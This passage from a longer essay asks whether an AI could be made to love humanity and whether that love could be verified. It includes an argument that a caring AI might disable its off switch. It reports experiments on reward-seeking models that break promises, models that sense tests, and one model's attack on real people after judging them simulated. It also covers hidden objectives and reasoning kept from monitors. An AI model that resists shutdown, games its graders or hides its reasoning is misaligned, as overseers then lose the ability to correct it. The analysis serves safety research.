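Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, draw a much more pessimistic lesson from evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the economist Robin Hanson summarizes their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing what process selected a mind tells you little about what it will want once its circumstances change. Selection favored people who had surviving offspring, yet people invented contraception. It also gave them a taste for energy-rich food, yet they made sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories. Either outcome would have been very hard to predict.

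An AI trained to care about people might likewise come to pursue something that merely accompanied care during training, such as being thanked. One participant in the forum discussion imagined an AI that makes itself feel good through token good deeds, and so forces itself onto everyone's phone to always be able to give directions to the nearest bathroom.

Eli Tyre takes a more hopeful view of evolution's record in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. Evolution didn't make people care about how many descendants they have, but he argues that it did make many of them care about status, an abstract thing that they recognize in very different settings and plan for years to obtain. People even seek prestige on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. Tyre later clarified that this is evidence only against the claim that selection can never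 do better than crude sensory substitutes, and doesn't show that alignment is easy.

Critics in the discussion had two good replies. The first was that "status" may just be a name for whatever people turn out to pursue, in which case evolution could hardly have failed to make people pursue it. The second was that people would learn to seek status anyway, because it brings influence, which is useful for almost any goal. Caring for somebody weaker is not useful in this general way.

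Parental love is better evidence for Tyre's view than status is. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, suggests asking separately how well evolution broke reproduction down into simpler goals and how well it got people to pursue those goals. Evolution did well by the second measure with parents. Contraception separated sex from reproduction, and many people now have one child or none, but those who have children still love them. Many also love adopted children, to whom they aren't related.

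However, adoption also shows that parental care can attach to targets that natural selection never favored. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is likewise raising young that don't carry its genes, and its own young die. Similarly, an AI with a powerful urge to nurture might find something it would rather nurture than humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the hopeful reading. They argue that it's easy to pick out in hindsight a drive that survived the modern world, but engineers would have to know beforehand which of an AI's drives would survive far greater changes.

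### Hinton's maternal instincts

Two years after Sutskever's interviews, his former teacher Geoffrey Hinton made nearly the same proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20% (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*), said AI companies were wrong to try to keep people dominant and AI submissive. "That's not going to work," he said, because the systems would be much smarter than people and would find ways around any control. He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

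Hinton emphasized control more than Sutskever had. Fortune (2025) reports that the only case he could cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby. If that is the only case, the arrangement is unusual. A baby's cry controls its mother only because her brain already responds to it. In mice, the calls of pups reach neurons that release oxytocin, a hormone that helps start maternal behavior. People would have to build a similar response into an AGI before their own cries had any effect on it.

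Hinton has kept making the case for maternal instincts. Zhao (2025) published an interview with him in December, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, and BetaKit covered his Toronto talk in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't think maternal instincts are a ready solution.

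Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted simpler built-in guardrails. illuminem reports that he named submission to humans and empathy, along with basic rules such as not running people over. His proposal combines the two options in Sutskever's poll, but Hinton's objection applies to submission, since a system much smarter than people may not stay submissive.

Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, objected to the goal at the same conference, saying, "I think that's the wrong way to frame it" (zhangxinyue, 2025). She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should ever have to give up their dignity. Her objection would stand even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, because people would still be in the position of babies.

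Others doubted the biology. Harrison Dupré, in *Mommy Issues*, asked whether a maternal instinct exists at all. The mouse research suggests that "maternal" is too narrow a word, since fathers and virgins can also care for young, and that some of what people credit to instinct comes from experience. Both findings are mildly encouraging for engineers. According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. But Wu and colleagues used a flash of light to make virgin male mice groom pups, so at least some of the chemistry may matter only because of its effect on neurons. Thagard also argued that a machine that simulates caring may stop when its incentives change, which is harder to answer.

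Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI who now runs the alignment company Softmax, is trying to supply something like the missing selection process. He thinks AI that merely follows instructions becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, because some users will have bad intentions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he wants AI that understands other minds and can genuinely care, and Softmax is building simulations in which many AI agents interact and may evolve cooperation. But cooperation often evolves because partners can return favors or punish cheats. Babies can't do either, and people might have little ability to repay or punish a superintelligence.

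## Could love for humanity be specified and verified?

A company that learned how to give an AI a lasting disposition would still have to choose the disposition and then find out whether the AI had acquired it.

### What would a loving AI try to achieve?

An AI that loved people could promote at least three things: their welfare, what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, or their power to choose for themselves. These usually call for the same action. For example, giving directions to a lost hiker who asks for them benefits her, gives her what she wants, and lets her go where she likes.

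They can conflict in a hospital. Suppose an AI runs the hospital, and a fifty-year-old woman there has lost so much blood that she will die without a transfusion. She is thinking clearly, understands what the doctors have told her, and refuses the transfusion on religious grounds.

If the AI promotes her welfare, it needs a theory of welfare. If welfare means health and years of enjoyable life, the AI has reason to give her the blood against her will, or to sedate her and never tell her. If welfare also includes living by one's convictions, the AI has to weigh perhaps thirty years of life against her faith, and the word "love" doesn't specify how to do that.

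If the AI promotes her informed preferences, it will first check whether her refusal rests on a mistake. If she had refused because she thought most transfusions kill the patient, the AI could correct her and she would probably accept. But she already knows the medical facts, so the remaining question is whether her belief about God is mistaken. An AI confident that no god forbids transfusions might conclude that she would want the blood if she were fully informed, and override her refusal to satisfy what it takes to be her own preferences.

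If the AI protects her power to choose, it will check that nobody is pressuring her, respect her refusal, and leave the offer open. A small change in the wording would reverse this result, even though this sounds like the safest of the three. An AI that tried to maximize the number of choices she makes in her lifetime would give her the transfusion anyway, because she would make more choices if she survived.

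Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, argues that care means accepting people as they are and also helping them to manage without the carer. One of his warning examples is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine feeds, clothes and houses everyone. The system kills infants who seem likely to grow up strong, because they would never be happy living in small rooms, and such a policy might be consistent with an AI's goal of promoting average happiness.

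But Christian also thinks carers must sometimes say no, and he lists four possible grounds. The carer may have goals of her own, the person may be grateful later, some of the person's purposes may be higher than others, or something may be objectively good for them. Parents can use any of these to stop a toddler from pushing a fork into a socket. None of them settles what to do about the woman in the hospital. Later gratitude is a particularly risky ground for a superintelligence, which could give her the blood, talk her out of her religion, and then cite her gratitude as justification.

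Even if a company never chose between these readings, its training method would still produce something like one of them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a person's goal from their behavior and adopts it. Such a system would infer that the woman wants no transfusion, but as Christian notes, it would also help a compulsive gambler gamble. Chatbots mostly learn from people's ratings of their answers, which Christian compares to seeking the approval of a focus group. Whether the woman received a transfusion might then depend on what the raters thought of her religion.

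### Conflicts between people

Loving "humanity" raises further questions, because what is good for one person can be bad for others. The AI might have to decide whether to protect a city by confining a man with an incurable infection for the rest of his life, and it could choose to confine him even if it loved him.

People not yet born could outnumber the living, just as sentient AIs might. If the AI expected 100 future people for every living person and counted them all equally, it might keep the entire current population poor to make their descendants slightly richer. If it counted only the living, it might leave those descendants a ruined planet.

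A parent's partiality gives little guidance on how an AI should love humanity. Few people think worse of a mother who pays for her daughter's piano lessons with money that could have saved a stranger's child, but an AI can't favor each of eight billion people over all the others.

### Would it let people switch it off?

An AI that loved people and knew far more than they did could have reason to ignore an order to shut down, just as a father who loves both his children keeps bathing his baby when his three-year-old orders him to leave the room. If the AI's love were slightly wrong, so that it cared about people's health but not their freedom, it would have just as much reason to resist, and people would be unable to correct the mistake.

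An AI that doubted its own judgment might welcome correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it thinks a plan has a 95% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm. If it acts alone, it expects to do

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units of good.

If people can recognize a harmful plan and stop it, the AI expects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 units with the off switch, so it should want them to keep it. But if people can't tell good plans from bad ones and stop half of them at random, the AI expects only 2.25 units, and its care for people gives it a reason to disable the switch. So an AI motivated only by care would accept correction only as long as it trusted human judgment, and Sutskever's argument assumes that human judgment will fail.

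Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tries to avoid depending on that trust. In January 2026 it published a constitution that it uses in training, and described it in *Claude's new constitution*. The earlier version was a list of principles. The new one is an attempt to train character mostly by explaining why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to generally give higher priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight than to ethics, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

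The same reasoning counts against relying on love alone. If developers can't be sure that the imprinting worked, they need a safeguard that works even if it didn't. If the AI accepts oversight, they can correct flaws in its love. But the same training has to instill both the love and the acceptance of oversight, so both might fail together. Oversight is also most useful while people can judge what the AI is doing, and Anthropic gives it priority only for the present phase of AI development.

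### Single-minded care

Sutskever himself said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that "we might not like the results" if a sufficiently powerful system did something sensible, such as caring for sentient life, in a very single-minded way. He suggested that the answer might be not to build the usual kind of reinforcement-learning agent, an AI that pursues reward. He noted that people tire of one reward and turn to another, and that the branches of a government limit one another by constantly fighting.

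Human parents have such limits too. They get tired, have jobs and friends, and sometimes leave their children alone for an afternoon. An AI that never tired of caring might supervise every meal and friendship, and each intervention might do some good on its own.

Sutskever blamed poor generalization for two weaknesses, one in learning human values and the other in pursuing them. In the hospital, an AI that took the woman's refusal for confusion would have the first weakness, because it would have failed to learn what she values. An AI with the second might understand her perfectly and respect patients' refusals in the hospital where it was trained, but stop respecting them once it ran every hospital in the country.

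### Learning care without a definition

The best reply to these difficulties is that developers may not need to define love. Turning a goal into a score often goes wrong, even in simple cases. Christian tells of an economist who gave his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, until she began force-feeding him water to earn more. But children learn what kindness is without a definition or a score, and at eighteen months many will open a door for an adult whose hands are full.

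Machines can learn from examples too. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a move they could neither describe in numbers nor demonstrate. A person watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, which took about an hour, the robot could land a backflip.

Love might be easier to instill than a theory of welfare. Sutskever told Patel that human emotions are fairly simple, and that this is why they still work in a world very different from the one they evolved in. On this view, an AI might need only a simple drive to care and a good understanding of people. But he also said that hunger misleads people when food is abundant, and a simple drive to care could mislead an AI in a similar way.

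The reply answers the complaint that Sutskever never defined love, but someone still has to judge the examples. The person watching the robot could see whether it had landed on its head, but people disagree about the woman in the hospital, so trainers have no agreed example to give. They also won't be able to judge many of a superintelligence's plans. Toddlers seem to be born with a drive to help, which a new neural network lacks. And an AI might learn something other than care that fits all the same examples.

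### Other explanations for kindness

An ordinary test can't show why an AI treats people kindly throughout its training. The AI may care about them. It may instead be seeking reward, doing whatever it believes will earn a high score from the process that grades its behavior. Or it may behave well whenever it suspects a test, so that its makers will release it with some other goal intact.

The differences would appear if the grader rewarded unkindness, or if the AI were sure that nobody was checking. Simply telling the AI that the grader wants something bad doesn't work well, since a capable model may take the statement as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs through training instead. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did the following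 with versions of OpenAI's o3 model:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these.
2. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finished tasks.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

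With a version from late in o3's training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed would earn reward. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies weren't just imitating behavior they had read about.

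The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. For a model trained to cheat on its tests, the average shift toward the grader's wishes was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The results show that training can make good conduct more dependent on reward, which Sutskever's imprinting would have to prevent. But these versions of o3 had received no safety training, and most of the tests involved programming, so the results don't show that the kindness of released chatbots is fake.

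Højmark and colleagues compared the grader's wishes with those of users and developers, which is closer to a test of obedience than of love. A test of love could compare what earns reward with what is good for someone. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that graders reward keeping lonely users talking, and another to believe that graders reward encouraging them to call a friend. An AI that cared about those users would treat them the same way in both cases. The researchers would have to ensure that neither copy inferred that what graders reward is good for users. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem in early experiments, when models guessed one party's wishes from another's.

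### When the AI suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model could notice every test and still pass honestly. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested", so Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that suspicion of a test had affected its behavior. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate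 of how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

The direction matters because suspicion can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A model that cared about people would not risk harming them because they were probably simulated.

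Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Asking an AI whether it cares about people is therefore a poor test, because a model may correctly describe the harm an action would do and take the action anyway.

Good conduct is also weak evidence that a model loves humanity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. That is reassuring about those models in that job, but a model that was seeking reward or recognized the test could have behaved the same way.

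Reading a model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also consider how to satisfy its testers without leaving a record. AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

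### Searching for hidden motives

Some audits have found motives that a model was trained to conceal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Four teams who didn't know this then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded by searching the training data, asking the model probing questions and examining its internal workings. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

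This is encouraging for Sutskever's proposal, because the hidden objective was a form of reward-seeking, one of the main motives that could be mistaken for love. It also suggests that outsiders who can only talk to an AI would struggle to judge its motives. But the auditors were looking for one planted fault in a model no smarter than they were. To verify love, they would have to rule out every other motive that could produce the same behavior, or detect the care directly.

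It might be possible to find the care itself. Sutskever suggested to Patel that human emotions may be simple enough to map in a form people can understand. Researchers can already find patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to particular concepts, and can strengthen or weaken them to see what changes. According to Højmark and colleagues, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

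If researchers found a similar pattern for affection, that would show that the model can distinguish affection from, say, politeness. If suppressing the pattern made the model treat people worse, that would also show that the pattern influences the model's behavior, much as killing galanin cells in mice showed that those cells matter for parenting.

Finding a pattern inside an AI that represents affection would not show that the AI loves anyone. A model needs some representation of affection to write a convincing letter from a mother to her son, and the pattern might be active because the mother is affectionate, or because the model predicts that raters will like a warm answer. The pattern also would not show that affection outweighs the model's other aims, or that the model feels anything. Better evidence would be a pattern that guides the AI's own decisions about people, even when kindness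 lowers its reward and the information available to it strongly suggests that nobody is checking.

### A test before superintelligence

Even good evidence of this kind would apply to the AI that the researchers tested, but Sutskever's proposal depends on the AI still loving humanity after it has exceeded their understanding.

Tests can predict an AI's later behavior only to a limited extent. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its makers can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 3 times in 10,000. At that upper limit, an AI that made a billion decisions a day would fail 300,000 times a day. The limit also holds only for situations like the ones in the tests. No test can offer an AI a real chance to take control of a country, so nobody would have seen whether the care it showed in small matters would last if it had that much power.

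The makers could repeat their tests as the AI grew, with help from earlier AIs they had reason to trust, so they would need to trust each result only until the next test. But the tests may be getting weaker. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to monitor afterward. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. People may therefore lose the ability to check an AI's motives well before it becomes a superintelligence.

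Repeated testing also works only if the AI keeps allowing the tests and lets its makers change it when it fails one. An AI that loved humanity and was sure of that love might see no reason to allow either.
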